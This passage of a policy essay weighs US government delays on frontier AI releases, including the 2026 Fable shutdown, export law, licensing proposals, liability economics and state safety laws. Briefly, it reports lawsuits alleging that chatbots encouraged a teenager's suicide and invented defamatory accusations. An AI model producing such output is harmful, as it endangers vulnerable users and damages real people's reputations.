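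Release by default is safe only if the agency can finish its work on time. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026), a proposal by a technology specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, reports that CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, but has still carried out more than 40 evaluations. With too few testers, the agency might miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through, or object to every model to protect itself.

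### How the 2026 measures compare

The government's measures fall well short of this scheme. The table compares the 31 July framework and the Commerce Department's 12 June letter with each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Unpublished framework | Commerce letter |
|---|---|---|
| Published threshold | No. Axios' sources say it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, without defining either | No |
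| Fixed deadline | 30 days. Whether officials can extend this is unknown | None known |
| Release if officials are silent | Unknown. The executive order disclaims any duty to obtain permission | No. Anthropic needed a licence before foreigners could use the models |
| Written reasons | Unknown | No specific account of the danger |
| Burden on the government | Unknown | No. Anthropic had to satisfy officials |
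| Court ruling within days | No such procedure has come to light | No. The customer's lawsuit ended without a ruling |

The government needs none of these safeguards if the framework is truly voluntary, because a developer can ignore it. But if companies cannot realistically refuse, the resemblance to Dallas is uncomfortable, because the review Axios described involves officials from several agencies, and a deadline does not help much if one office can keep the others waiting.

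The framework's seven pages would probably resolve most of the unknowns. Protect Democracy is suing for them in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the group wanted a court order by the end of September for any unclassified material. A White House spokesperson replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

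The group also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. The government's index of withheld records, which Bot Mutiny summarises, lists no such terms.

Some of the secrecy is plausibly justified. Parts of the framework may bear on national security, and the government says it drew the trusted partners' names from developers' confidential customer lists.

The government has a weaker reason for withholding the legal authority. It claims only that the draft order it cites is privileged internal or legal advice, not that releasing it would endanger national security. A draft order has no legal force, so the public still does not know which law officials think they are using. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

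In October, Conner still could not say which models the framework covers or whether developers may share models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). A developer outside the meetings therefore cannot tell whether its next model needs a review. A published threshold would solve this problem.

### Whether using a model is an export

Even a delay with every safeguard is unlawful if the agency has no statutory power to impose it. This requirement is separate from the First Amendment and would apply even if releasing a model were not speech.

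Commerce based its June letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One lets the government put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls unprecedented. Commerce also did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

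Commerce also had to show that giving someone access to Fable was an export. That would be fairly easy if Anthropic sent the weights to a server in Toronto. Giving the weights to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would probably count too, because the deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Canadian lawyer who asks Fable to edit a contract receives only text, not the weights.

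The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a stretch to treat this as a release of the model. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

The government's best reply is probably that a Chinese laboratory could copy some of Fable's abilities through distillation, without seeing its weights. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. If sharing object code does not count as an export despite that possibility, letting someone use a model should not easily count as one because of distillation.

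Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which a dangerous answer might itself be an export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. The theory would fit a request for a working cyber weapon much better than a request to edit a contract. To justify blocking every use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers.

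Congress seems to have doubted that existing law covered remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Based on the published arguments, Commerce had a reasonable claim to control foreign employees' access to the weights, but its claim to control ordinary users was doubtful.

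### The Legion case

Legion LegalTech, the customer whose Canadian developers lost access, raised these doubts in a federal court in Washington, D.C. on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company had a contractual right to use Fable and had built it into its own product. It argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and the president's emergency economic powers allow. The emergency-powers statute excludes "informational materials", which Legion argued include Fable and its answers.

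Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance. Rasser calls the doctrine central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs. The doctrine offers a promising argument against using export rules to control the general public's access to AI, though the government could answer that Congress plainly meant to give Commerce wide power over dangerous technology.

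No court chose between them. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that the company had voluntarily dropped its claims. The legal status of hosted access is therefore as uncertain as it was before the letter.

Short delays tend to end before a court can review them. Legion told the court that ground lost to competitors during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact", but the 18 days of controls ended before a judge ruled. Courts can sometimes rule on a dispute that has ended if it is likely to happen again and would always end too quickly for review, but only if someone continues the case. Under the Freedman safeguards, the government would have had to start the case itself.

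The export statute makes review even harder, because Congress exempted decisions under it from the general law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. Challengers can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute, as Legion did. They are much less able to argue that officials misjudged the evidence, which was the main issue in the Fable dispute.

### Proposals for a statute

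Most commentators on the June shutdown want Congress to replace improvised powers with a statute, but they disagree about how much power the government should get. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting officials "block or deter deployment" of a model if third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

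The Fable case shows that third-party assessment is not enough by itself. Rasser recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the company's findings about the jailbreak to the treasury secretary. Amazon was a third party, but it was also Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. A statute would have to define which assessors count as independent and let the developer respond to their findings.

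Rasser proposes the most detailed timetable. A new agency would have 30 days to review a model before release, with outside validation and written findings. For an urgent threat, it could complete an emergency review in 72 hours and then impose a temporary order, which it would have to justify fully in writing within 30 days. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and the government would carry the burden of proof.

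The remedies would also vary with the danger. A narrow jailbreak might lead only to a patch and extra monitoring, while moderate help to criminals might justify restricting who can use the model. Under this scheme, officials who received Amazon's report would have had options between ignoring it and switching off two models worldwide.

Rasser's plan meets most of the Freedman safeguards, but it does not require the agency to go to court before or soon after it blocks a model, so the developer would apparently have to sue. That could be enough under O'Connor's view in the Dallas case, but it would be risky if a court saw the review as a judgment on content.

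Mark and Scher also favour approval before release and treat the major questions doctrine as an obstacle that any federal scheme has to overcome. An explicit grant of power from Congress would be the safest way to overcome it.

Vagle's proposed First Amendment protections for licensing weights would also cover open-weight models, which the 2026 framework does not cover. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* focuses more on who does the testing. It proposes that Congress give CAISI the leading role in evaluation, whereas the executive order relies on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies.

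The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, limited by compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to override him. It would apply these limits to any restriction on an AI model, whichever law the government used. This matters because if Congress created a careful licensing scheme but left export powers untouched, officials who disliked the scheme's deadlines could avoid them by sending another letter under those powers.

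In August the think tank described two newly introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. Neither was law yet, and Congress had not decided who could hold back a model or on what evidence.

### Europe and China

The European Union lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act's timetable gave the Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model and formally request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threshold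 and the procedure are public, unlike the American framework's, but the Commission can make its request without first going to court.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment before the launch of public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, and regulators register a service before it opens. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 is unusually specific, with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a required pass rate of 90%. But many of the questions concern politics, including whether answers fit "core socialist values". A precise threshold helps developers predict whether they will pass, but it does little to protect free speech when officials use it to check opinions.

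### Objections to any licence

Some critics would reject even a well-designed licence. In the Freedman case, Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black agreed that the conviction should be overturned. But they would have abolished film censorship altogether, however quick, because they thought better procedures made it more tolerable but not legitimate.

Critics of AI licensing rely more on practical arguments. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has flaws and companies routinely patch them, so a newly found jailbreak is not a national security crisis. The blog Out of Control warns against approving AI models the way drugs are approved, and predicts that Anthropic will propose such a system to replace export controls. It still wants a federal safety statute with clear standards, so it objects to licences before release rather than to regulation in general.

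The patching argument is good for a hosted model with a minor flaw, because the developer can fix it for everyone at once. It is weaker if attackers can do serious damage before the patch arrives, and it fails for weights that people have already downloaded.

In response to concerns about delay, Rasser argues that a 30-day review would mostly overlap with tests developers already do, and that companies can plan for a known date. That is probably true of large developers that spend months testing each model. A smaller company might have to add the whole month to its schedule. A mandatory review would also delay every harmless model above the threshold, whereas the June letter shut down two models.

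Officials can hold models back even without a licensing requirement, which weakens the critics' case. In June 2026 the United States had no licensing statute for AI, but the government still took Fable away from users around the world for almost three weeks.

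## What liability after the fact can deter

Critics of licensing usually want developers to pay for harm instead. Liability would make the developer of the imagined flaw-finding model careful only if it expects victims to sue and win, and could pay the damages.

### How damages and fines encourage care

American tort law has two main rules for deciding who pays for an injury. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes, no matter how careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable.

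In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell models how much care a company takes under strict liability and under negligence. The company spends x on care, and spending more lowers p(x), the chance of an accident that would cost its victims h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, the company bears both costs, so it chooses this level. Under negligence, it pays for the harm only if it took less care than courts require, so it also chooses this level if courts require it.

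Suppose, with invented numbers, that break-ins using the flaw-finding model would cost hospitals $500 million, and that better filters costing $10 million would cut the chance of these break-ins from 10% to 2%. The filters would prevent $40 million of expected harm, so a developer that would have to pay for the harm would install them under either rule.

The rules differ in who bears the remaining 2%, which amounts to $10 million in expected harm. The developer pays for it under strict liability, and the hospitals do under negligence. If the release would earn only $8 million after the cost of the filters, a developer would withhold the model under strict liability but release it under negligence.

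Both calculations assume that the developer can pay and that the hospitals always sue. A fine set by statute doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, so a state can act before a disaster, for example by fining a company that fails to publish a safety plan. But the fine deters only if the company would rather comply than risk paying it.

### Shavell's four conditions

Two years earlier, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) had asked when a government should rely on liability and when it should regulate. His answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

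Liability works better when companies understand their own risks better than officials do. AI developers know how they trained a model and what their users ask it, and they have far more staff than CAISI, the government's testing unit. Officials may know more about attackers, particularly from classified intelligence. Both may know little about a model's new ability, and liability will not deter a developer that badly underestimates a danger.

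A developer's ability to pay matters less for ordinary accidents than for disasters. A large developer could compensate one hospital for a week of lost business, but probably not a country whose power grid had failed.

A lawsuit also looks unlikely after a cyberattack. A hospital may not discover who attacked it, let alone which model the attacker used.

Liability does cost less to run than review before release, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas reviewers must examine harmless models too. Only a handful of frontier models come out each year, so the saving in officials' time is modest. Sparing users the wait for each model is probably a larger benefit.

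Shavell concluded that direct limits should play an important part in controlling activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, and that liability suits the ordinary risks tort law already handles. AI doesn't fit neatly into either group because the same model can cause a small, traceable loss to one customer or contribute to a disaster.

### A harm too large to pay for

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it causes. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000, who has the same financial reason to avoid an accident costing $100,000 as one costing $30,000, because they can lose only $30,000 either way.

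The same problem could affect even a very rich AI developer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm and a $2 billion precaution would halve that chance, but the developer can pay at most $100 billion.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
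| Developer's expected payment under strict liability | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Developer's expected payment under negligence, if courts require the precaution | $1 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |

The precaution costs $2 billion and is worth $5 billion to society, so the developer ought to take it. But under strict liability, the precaution would save the developer only $500 million, so the developer skips it.

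Negligence works slightly better here because a careful developer pays nothing, but the gain of $1 billion is still less than the precaution costs. The developer would need at least $200 billion in assets for the precaution to be worthwhile under negligence, and $400 billion under strict liability. Shavell proves that, in general, negligence starts to produce proper care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does.

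A developer's stock market value probably overstates what it could pay, because a disaster of this size would also ruin its share price. But the calculation considers only financial motives. Managers may not want to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public although no law required it to. A government that relied on such motives would depend on the conscience of every company, including the least careful one. Some harms also cannot be repaired by any payment.

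### Insurance, asset rules and prison

Compulsory insurance could close much of the gap. If an insurer covered the whole $1 trillion at a fair price, the premium would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it. The developer would then spend $2 billion on the precaution to save $5 billion in premiums. It wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because it would pay $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of only $1 billion.

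Compulsory insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless companies the same. Shavell shows that compulsory cover can then make things worse, because a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care, while an uninsured one at least risks its own assets. An insurer could check whether a developer had installed a particular filter, but it would find it harder to judge whether staff took warning signs seriously. It would also have no record of past AI disasters from which to calculate a premium, and few insurers could pay a $1 trillion claim.

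A government could instead let only companies with large assets develop the most dangerous models. Shavell (2005) cites existing rules that require drivers, hazardous-waste firms, builders and banks to hold assets or insurance. But requiring enough assets to cover a $1 trillion loss would exclude almost every developer, including ones that could afford the $10 billion of expected harm.

A tax equal to the expected harm would avoid this problem. The developer would pay $10 billion on release, or $5 billion if it had taken the precaution, and it could afford either. But officials would have to estimate the chance of disaster in advance, the same difficult forecast that a licensing official has to make.

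Making parent companies share the liability puts more assets at risk, and the threat of prison can deter managers whose company has run out of money. But prison is expensive, and Mayton's objection applies here too, because a vaguely defined offence could frighten managers into holding back safe models.

### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes in which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes that courts act earlier, after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger, by awarding punitive damages on top of the victim's losses. Developers would then expect to pay an amount "roughly equal to the amount of harm they expect to cause".

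In the $1 trillion example, the expected harm is $10 billion but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion, a gap of $9 billion. Suppose the model also has a 20% chance of a smaller accident that shuts down one hospital and reveals the same fault. A punitive award of $45 billion after that accident would close the gap by adding $9 billion to the developer's expected costs.

If the precaution halved the risk of catastrophe but left the smaller accident as likely as before, the court would award $22.5 billion instead. Taking the precaution would then save the developer $4.5 billion in expected punitive damages and $0.5 billion in ordinary liability. The $5 billion total equals the precaution's value to society, so the developer would pay the $2 billion it costs.

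The method works only if a smaller accident is reasonably likely to come first as a warning. If the chance of that accident were only 2%, the award would have to be $450 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. He also accepts that if one laboratory pushes the leading laboratories to move faster and take less care, liability can't sensibly make that laboratory pay for the resulting harm.

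A developer could also prevent the smaller accidents that serve as warnings without making a catastrophe less likely. If it protected hospitals so well that the smaller accident became ten times less likely, its expected punitive damages would fall from $9 billion to $0.9 billion, even if the chance of catastrophe stayed at 1%. Weil concedes this problem in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would base the award largely on how much preventing the smaller harm also tends to prevent the catastrophe, but a court would have to estimate this from very little experience.

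The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would satisfy due process. If the hospital had lost $100 million, a $45 billion award would be 450 times its loss. The Court added in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's award would mostly reflect harm that had not happened to anyone, so courts would have to make a large exception to accept it.

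Weil's framework combines punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) event notice. The insurance requirement seems easier to adopt, because legislatures already require insurance for other dangerous activities and insurers would have a reason to demand independent tests. The insurance would cover disasters only up to the amount insurers could pay.

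### Proving who caused the harm

Under all these rules, the hospital normally has to show that the developer's model more likely than not contributed to the break-in. With a hosted model, the developer's records might help, but Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, and a hospital could discover an attack months later. With an open-weight model, the developer has no such records.

Similar models make it harder to prove which one an attacker used. Anthropic found in June that eight models could write the exploit at issue in the Fable dispute. If a hospital knew only that its attacker had used one of eight equally likely models, the chance that it was any particular one would be 12.5%. That would be too low to hold any developer liable, so no developer would have to pay or have a financial reason to prevent the next attack.

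Courts could make each developer pay 12.5% of the damage. California's highest court did something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), when women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not identify the manufacturer. The court let them recover from drug companies according to market share. AI models differ in their safeguards much more than batches of one drug do, so a careful developer could fairly object to paying the same share as a careless one.

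Even if the hospital identifies the model, the developer can blame the criminal. According to the Cato Institute's *Products Liability Gathering Storm*, tort law traditionally did not hold a defendant liable for what third parties did. But a defendant whose own conduct helped cause the injury could not escape liability merely because someone else also contributed. Modern courts usually ask whether the misuse was foreseeable. A developer that tested its model's hacking ability before release would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable, although it could still argue that its filters were reasonable.

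Most of the prominent lawsuits so far have not involved an unidentified attacker. In the Garcia case, over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user, Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The case settled before a jury could decide whether the design had caused the boy's death.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and discussed suicide methods with him. They had his saved conversations, so the model's output was easier to prove than it would be in an anonymous cyberattack. OpenAI denied causing his death and said he had misused the product in breach of its terms. The case shows that causation and misuse can be disputed even when the model's output is known.

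### When free-speech law limits damages

A developer facing such a claim may also have a First Amendment defence. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the leading case on damages, the Supreme Court overturned an Alabama jury's award of $500,000 to L. B. Sullivan, a Montgomery city commissioner, over a civil-rights advertisement that contained some errors. The Court held that a public official can win damages for a false statement about official conduct only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

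The award was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel law. The Court observed that fear of such damages could inhibit speech more than fear of prosecution, which supports Mayton's argument that punishment can silence people as effectively as censorship. It also held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose strict liability for defamation even when the victim is a private person, at least on matters of public concern. Strict liability for everything a model writes would therefore face a serious objection if courts treat its outputs as speech.

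In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction, holding that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A model's essay praising sabotage would probably be protected too, if it counts as anyone's speech.

Detailed instructions get less protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a murder manual that a contract killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. An AI developer that tries to block hacking requests has no such intention, so the ruling is of limited help to the hospital.

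Judges have also been reluctant to make publishers pay for honest mistakes. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book, and found that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. A hospital harmed by a model's bad written advice could face the same objection, but it would have a much better claim if a model broke into its network by itself, because it would be suing over what the software did.

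Volokh, in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), argues that AI companies can be liable when their models invent damaging claims about real people. A company that is told about a specific false statement and lets its model keep repeating it may have the knowledge that *Sullivan* requires. For private victims, he would let courts ask whether a reasonable developer would have designed the system differently.

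In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, finding neither negligence nor actual malice and no recoverable damages. The company's warnings that ChatGPT could make errors helped its defence.

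Under these rules, ChatGPT stayed on the market while the judge considered the case. That is an advantage of damages over a delay, although a developer may still block lawful answers to avoid the cost of a lawsuit.

### What the state laws punish

Three states now fine developers for breaking specific safety duties. Their laws deal much more with what companies must disclose than with which models they may release.

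| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety-framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, and protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on new models | Assess catastrophic risks, publish a framework, protect whistleblowers and undergo independent audits |
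| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for urgent cases |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

New York nearly went further by prohibiting large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version with this prohibition in December 2025, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 removed it. The amended version also removed compulsory audits and lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

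The Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July, restored audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) predicts that the three laws will work as a national standard, since developers offer the same models in all three states. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, incident reports will go to the state's emergency agency and its attorney general.

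The fines are small compared with the money at stake. If the flaw-finding model earns $20 million a month, a $1 million fine equals a day and a half of sales. In the $1 trillion example, a developer that promised the precaution in its safety framework and then skipped it would save $2 billion and risk a first fine of $1 million. The fines may be large enough to make developers publish reports on time, but they are too small to make them take expensive precautions.

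The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also covers fewer dangers than its title might suggest. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed the flaw-finding model step by step against one hospital, the attack would probably not count, even if patients died. The law probably would not have required a report of the Fable jailbreak either, because nobody reported any resulting harm.

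The act gives victims no right to sue over violations, but preserves their rights under other laws. It may help them indirectly, because a developer's published framework shows what the company considered sensible. If the developer broke a promise in its framework, a hospital's lawyers could use that as evidence of negligence. The developer can still argue that someone else caused the harm.

Fines for failing to disclose information also raise free-speech questions, because disclosure laws compel companies to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes an early challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win. xAI appealed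 the decision.

Courts are fairly lenient when a law requires a company to state plain, uncontroversial facts about its product. They have been stricter when a law requires a company to give opinions. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online businesses report on risks to children, partly because it required them to "opine" on harmful content. An AI developer could make a similar objection to a requirement to summarise its model's catastrophic risks, which takes more judgement than listing data sources. States would find it easier to defend requirements to report test results and past incidents.

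### Using liability and regulation together

A government can use both regulation and liability, and *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows why the combination might help. Regulators don't know enough to set the right standard for each company, while liability is too weak a deterrent for companies that can't pay damages or might not be sued. A minimum standard can correct some of the carelessness that liability doesn't deter, and liability can lead the riskiest companies to take more care than the standard requires.

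*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) identifies another problem with liability, which applies even to companies with unlimited money. A developer often doesn't know how much care a court will later demand. The same researchers' 1987 working paper shows that slight uncertainty can make a company too careful, because a little more spending on care greatly reduces its chance of losing in court. Great uncertainty can make a company too careless, because extra care then barely changes that chance. The working paper gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology with unclear standards, and the standards for frontier AI in 2026 seem at least as unclear.

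A compulsory minimum helps when a company would otherwise do too little, because the company then knows that no court will accept less. But the minimum makes an already overcautious company even more cautious. If liability remains, the best minimum is lower than it would be otherwise. Suppose that 30 days of testing would be ideal and that fear of lawsuits produces only 20. A minimum somewhat below 30 could then be enough, because liability would lead the developer to test for the remaining days. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later showed that the argument needs one mild extra assumption.

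This supports combining modest testing duties with liability for damages from ordinary cyberattacks. It gives much less support to a low minimum requirement for catastrophes, because Kolstad and colleagues left bankruptcy out of their model. If a developer can pay for only a tenth of the harm, liability adds little incentive to take care, and precaution depends mostly on the minimum requirement.

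The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer worry more about lawsuits that discourage useful innovation. They propose that meeting a safety standard should sometimes excuse a company from liability and sometimes only reduce what it pays. A developer that had waited 30 days for approval would like this rule, since it would otherwise face both the delay and full liability. But if reviewers had missed the flaw, a full excuse would leave the hospital with no claim. It would also remove the developer's financial reason to report problems that only it knew about.

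## Which mistakes can be undone

Relying on liability will sometimes allow the release of a dangerous model, and relying on delays will sometimes hold back a safe one. How bad either mistake is depends partly on whether it can be undone. People often call one of them irreversible without saying what cannot be reversed. They may be making any of three independent claims: that a released model cannot be recalled, that the harm it caused cannot be repaired, or that the time lost to a delay cannot be recovered.

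### Recalling a model and repairing its harm

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter. No developer could switch off an open-weight model like that, and users can also remove its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

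Withdrawing a hosted model only stops further use. If criminals had already used the imagined flaw-finding model to write a working attack, they would still have it. If someone had stolen the weights, switching off the developer's servers would not stop the thief from running the model.

Recalling a model does not undo the harm it has already caused. If a hosted model helped someone disable a hospital's emergency systems, the developer could shut it down an hour later, but that would not bring back the patients who died in the meantime. By contrast, an open-weight model that gives poor legal advice cannot be recalled, but money can mostly compensate its victims.

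Permanence alone is a weak reason to delay a release. Nobody can retrieve a newspaper from its readers either, yet courts protect newspapers from government delays. The case for delay is much stronger when the possible harm is also irreparable.

### Time lost to a restraint

The argument about lost time comes from a murder case. In October 1975, police found six members of one family dead in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people. They arrested Erwin Simants, who confessed, and reporters arrived from across the country. A judge feared that the coverage would make it impossible to find an unbiased jury. Nebraska's courts barred the press from reporting the confession until the court had seated a jury, a ban that lasted from 27 October to 7 January.

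In *Nebraska Press v. Stuart* (1976), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the order. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a prior restraint has "an immediate and irreversible sanction". The order had silenced the Nebraska papers before any appeal, and no later ruling could have restored the ten weeks they lost.

Burger considered the objection that the order only postponed the news. He accepted that some news and most commentary can wait without serious injury, and that responsible editors often hold a story while they check it. But he wrote that delays "imposed by governmental authority are a different matter", because editors choose their own delays, which are usually slight.

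This applies only partly to AI models. A confession is most newsworthy before the trial, but a model that can find software flaws in June can still find them in July. Most users who wait a month lose little beyond that month's use. The hospital is an exception, because during that month criminals using older tools might break in through a flaw the new model would have found.

How much a delay hurts a developer depends on whether its competitors have to wait too. The dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5. Holding back one company's model for 30 days could therefore use up more than a third of the time before its successor arrives. If every developer waits the same 30 days, none falls behind the others, and the public gets each model a month later. A routine review therefore does less competitive damage than an equally long order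 against one firm.

Developers also delay their own releases, as Burger's editors did. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back its model's weights while it completed safety work. That was a sensible time to pause, since Z.ai could not take the weights back after releasing them.

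### A power that stays

Burger also warned more broadly that governments' past suspensions of rights in wartime, including the right to trial by a civilian court, were a reason not to suspend explicit guarantees in other emergencies. The worry with AI is that officials will get the power to delay releases because of one alarming model and then keep it for ordinary ones.

Government powers to delay releases can last a long time. Maryland's film censors carried on until 1981, 16 years after the Supreme Court found their procedure unconstitutional in Freedman v. Maryland. However, Parliament let press licensing lapse, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable after 18 days. Liability laws are also hard to repeal, but officials can impose a delay on a particular company overnight, so an old power to delay is easier to misuse than an old rule about damages.

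Congress could make this mistake easier to undo by giving the power to delay releases an expiry date. Officials would then have to persuade lawmakers to renew it, and could use the record of past reviews as evidence. An expiry date helps only if that record is public, and the 2026 framework's records are not.

### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out the case for waiting before taking an irreversible step. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered a government deciding whether to develop a natural area that it could never restore. If the government will know more later, it should weigh the lost chance to use that knowledge against the benefits of developing now. Claude Henry (1974) independently reached a similar result and showed that a planner who treats the average forecast as certain will choose the irreversible option too often.

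A hypothetical dam is equally likely to be worth $100 million or to do $80 million of net damage, and a survey will show which within a year. Building now is worth $10 million on average. Waiting for the survey and building only if the result is favorable is worth $50 million on average, minus a year's lost benefits. The $40 million difference is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

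This option value depends on how hard the decision is to undo and whether the government learns anything while it waits. If the government could cheaply remove the dam and restore the valley, it could build now and correct the mistake later, so waiting would gain much less. Without a survey, the government would know no more after a year's delay than it did before. Similarly, a 30-day hold on a model has no option value if officials learn nothing during that time.

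### Learning over time and learning from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models this problem for AI. In the model, industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but might turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some of the industries that switched cannot switch back.

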